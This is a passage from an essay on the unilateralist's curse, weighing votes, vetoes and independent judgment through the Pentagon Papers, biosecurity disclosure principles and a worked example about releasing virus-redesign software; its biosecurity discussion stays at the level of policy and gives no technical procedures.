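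Someone who feels sure of her own judgment may wonder why a vote should bind her. Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 draft compares its answer to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. Raz argued that people should normally accept an authority if obeying it leads them to do what they have reason to do more reliably than relying on themselves would. In the table, a person who follows the majority errs 3% of the time, while one who decides alone errs 16% of the time. She will sometimes be right when the majority is wrong, but she can't reliably identify those cases by how sure she feels.

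### Whose votes count

Deferring to one's peers is a bad idea if the peers are doing harm. The 2013 draft gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by pulling out. The bosses might believe they serve the common good, and the principle of conformity would then help them stay together. More generally, the principle could make already powerful groups better at coordinating.

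Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case for the principle. He was a military analyst who in 1971 gave the *New York Times* the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Few people could have leaked it, since officials had made only 15 copies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most of those few presumably thought that leaking was wrong. In *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, Ellsberg recalls that a friend who had recently held a top secret clearance suggested in 1969 that he release the study. He found this extraordinary, because he never heard of anyone else who had held such a clearance, apart from himself, suggesting anything like it. If he had imagined a vote among those who could leak the study and gone along with the result, he would have kept quiet.

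Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders. Polls give some evidence of how outsiders would have voted. Gallup (2021) reports a late June 1971 survey in which 58% of Americans who had heard of the articles said the newspapers had done the right thing and 29% said the wrong thing. But in a Harris survey that summer, described in *The Polls* (1971), 70% agreed that newspapers shouldn't publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security, and 58% agreed that people had to know the truth about how the country got into the war. The public's verdict therefore depended heavily on the question, and Ellsberg had to predict it before anyone had read the papers.

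Outsiders usually don't know the secret, and nobody can tell them without releasing it. Ellsberg ran into this problem when he tried to persuade a senator to release the study. William Fulbright held back, and George McGovern agreed but changed his mind a week later. In *Pentagon Papers*, an excerpt from his memoir, Ellsberg recalls his wife asking why he was so sure that he was right and the senators were wrong. He said they might be right, but they hadn't read the documents, so he had to rely on his own judgment. He then showed her some of the documents, and she told him to expose them.

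The 2013 draft suggests that people in this position imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. This is a weak safeguard, because the person imagining the vote also decides what the voters think. Theodore Hall could easily have imagined a well-informed world voting to end the American nuclear monopoly.

The senators' reluctance was also poor evidence that leaking would do harm. McGovern was running for president, and Fulbright's aide feared that the Senate would lose access to classified material. Other people's silence is evidence against acting only if they are silent because they think acting would do harm. It should therefore be stronger evidence when speaking out would have posed little risk to them or brought them credit, as publishing usually does for scientists.

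Ellsberg's example gives little support to anyone who wants to leak a weapon design. He revealed what a government had done, and its citizens had a strong claim to know. The officials who might have voted against the leak also had an interest in protecting their own conduct from scrutiny.

Who gets a vote matters for technology too. Suppose that 20 biologists could once have made mirror bacteria, but ten gave up the work because they thought it too dangerous. If the remaining ten favour it by seven to three, a vote among those who can still do it would approve the work, even though all 20 would reject it by 13 to seven. A vote limited to people able to do the work would leave out Kate Adamala, who gave up her project because of the danger.

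Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle it. They also ask whether the voters should include everyone the step would affect, or only people competent to judge it. But it may be unfair to give a vote to a country that would cool the planet whatever the result, since it would influence the others without giving up anything itself. Limiting the vote to those who can act at least makes the voters easier to identify.

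### Vetoes and borrowed opinions

Reviewing risky work before publication can create the opposite problem. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, points out that if any one reviewer can stop a blog post, stopping it is as unilateral as posting it. He also suspects that people sometimes cite the curse to justify censorship that protects some group's power. One reader replied that the reviewers could vote.

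But a veto is sometimes better than a vote. Suppose that three reviewers each independently have a 16% chance of misjudging a post. If any of them can veto it, they will block about 40% of good posts but let through only 0.4% of harmful ones. If the majority decides, they will block about 7% of good posts and let through about 7% of harmful ones. If good and harmful posts are equally common, the veto is better only when a harmful post does more than about five times as much damage as a good one does good. A veto may therefore be better for a virus sequence, though a vote is better for most writing.

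Davis also suggested that readers' votes after publication might be enough of a check, because readers would use them to punish people who posted something harmful. Another reader noted that this works for small, repeated mistakes but doesn't undo the harm when someone posts a stranger's address.

A more basic objection is that deference can make a vote less reliable by giving the voters the same errors. If the errors of the five people in the table are independent, the average of their estimates has the wrong sign about 1% of the time. If half the variation in their errors comes from a shared source, such as a respected colleague whom they all copy, that rises to about 10%.

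Copying others is sometimes sensible because, as *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) acknowledges, if everyone around you behaves differently, they may know something you don't. But its case studies show that conformity sometimes makes scientists' beliefs less accurate, and in its model of scientific communities the effects are complex. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts are more reliable as a group when each judges for themselves. *Value of Independence between Experts* rejects his argument but reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that more independent experts make better use of their different viewpoints.

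The commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* who imagined most people following one guru suggested a way to avoid this: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Bostrom and colleagues have a similar slogan, so they and their critics partly agree. The advice is hard to follow because a group that wants to prevent independent action may also discourage independent thought. It might help if members wrote down their estimates before hearing anyone else's.

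### General rules and specific harms

David Hornbein instead advises arguing about specific harms without appealing to general rules. A colleague can check a claim that a paper would help people evade a vaccine. A general warning that acting alone is risky is much harder to answer, because it is true of good projects as well as bad ones.

Crawford and colleagues describe how holding back can go wrong in biology. People shut down discussions by calling something an information hazard, and can't explain why because the explanation might be hazardous too. They think this secrecy may push the discussion to places where nobody is careful, and that dangerous work may continue because those who could object never hear of it. But sometimes the explanation really is hazardous, which is why Drew Endy wouldn't name the useful tricks in the horsepox paper. In such cases, the objector could explain the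 harm privately to a few people both sides trust.

Armstrong's 2016 reply helps show when specific arguments aren't enough. He draws on an idea associated with Edmund Burke, that the collective wisdom in institutions and traditions restrains dangerous tendencies. But researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous defended their work with internal reviews, reviewers who shared their priorities and general appeals to the value of knowledge. Those methods suit ordinary research but were not designed for a small chance of a pandemic.

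Armstrong also thinks that a large technology company should worry about the curse more than a small one. A large company can give a new product to a huge number of people at once, and governments may find a popular product hard to regulate away even if it does harm. A general rule of caution therefore seems most useful where nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

### Deciding what to disclose

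Lewis and colleagues respond to Hornbein's demand for specifics with principles for biology. One is to look for hazards before doing the work, because once a result exists, more people know about it and the researchers want credit for it. Lists of dangerous experiments help, but work that looks harmless can also be risky. For instance, a study of how a common drug works might help someone make a germ that resists it.

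They add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for more caution, because underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it. If a danger is equally likely to be ten times greater or ten times smaller than it seems, on average it is about five times as great as it seems. For the same reason, research that clarifies the size of a hazard is especially valuable.

Another principle is to ask whom the information would help, and how much, compared with what is already public. Crawford and colleagues point out that the question should cover careless people as well as malicious ones. A careful researcher might casually mention a project she dropped because it could end in disaster, and an overly optimistic colleague might take it up.

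The last principle is to disclose information in the way that most favours defenders over attackers. Complete secrecy does not always do this, and it did not with the botulinum toxin. Scientists can instead check who is asking for the data, publish a result without pointing out how to misuse it, or leave out practical know-how. Crawford and colleagues suggest that telling a single key researcher can sometimes bring nearly all the benefit. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. Lewis and colleagues also mention writing in specialist jargon, but that protects less than it did in 2018, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain the jargon.

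### A worked decision

Suppose a biologist has written a program that redesigns harmless viruses so that the immune system doesn't detect them. Doctors could use these viruses to carry working genes into patients, but someone else might use the program to make a dangerous virus harder to treat. Before she puts the code online, she should ask how much informed people disagree about releasing it, how many others could release something similar and how soon, and whether anyone could undo the release.

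She first asks four colleagues to write down their estimates separately. On a scale where a typical error is 1, she puts the value of releasing the code at +1.2, and they put it at +0.3, −0.6, −0.9 and −1.5. The average is −0.3, and three of the five estimates are negative. If their errors are independent and she had no earlier reason to expect either answer, there is about a one in four chance that releasing the code would do more good than harm. She shouldn't release it yet, but the evidence is weak, so she should find out why they disagree, since the most pessimistic colleague may know something the others don't.

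If she couldn't ask anyone, the number of people who could act would matter more. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, if ten laboratories could write such a program, each should act only on an estimate above about 1.5, so her +1.2 wouldn't be enough. If only one other laboratory could do it, the threshold would be 0.54 and she should go ahead. Now that she has her colleagues' estimates, she can rely less on raising her threshold, though she still doesn't know what the other laboratories think.

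How much she would achieve by waiting depends on how soon others would act. Suppose somebody else would release a similar program in two years on average, and companies that make DNA need six months to start screening orders for the program's designs. If releases happen at random, there is a 78% chance that nobody else will release one in those six months. If the average wait were only two months, the chance would be 5%. In that case she should warn the companies at once, because her silence would protect them for only a few weeks.

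Nobody could recall the code once people had copied it. A more reversible option is to keep the code and run it for hospitals whose identity she has checked, refusing suspicious requests. Patients would get some of the benefit, and she would learn how people try to use the program. She could also share it with a few laboratories that work on treatments. If the danger turned out to be small, she could still publish, though some patients would have missed out on a better treatment during the delay. This option gives her a lot of power over who benefits, so she should agree on a date for her colleagues to review the decision.

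The three views lead to different advice if we ignore this compromise. Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle, she should accept the three-to-two vote, even though she still thinks her colleagues are mistaken. Hornbein would have her ask the three in the majority to name a specific harm. She should then publish if they can say only that one person shouldn't decide such things, but hold back if they can show that existing treatments would fail against the program's designs, even if the vote had gone the other way.

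On the third view, the vote matters less than what would happen if she waited. If a rival will release an equally good program next month, she should spend the month helping defenders. If nobody else would write one for ten years, and thousands of people could misuse it without much skill, she should want much more than a bare majority before publishing.

The views also disagree when the majority favours publication. Suppose the vote was three to two in favour, she voted against, and only she had the code. Withholding it would then be a veto, and under the principle of conformity she should publish. Under Hornbein's advice, she could refuse if she could point to a specific harm. On the third view, she has more reason to hesitate than if a rival had the same program, because her decision would determine whether anyone got it.
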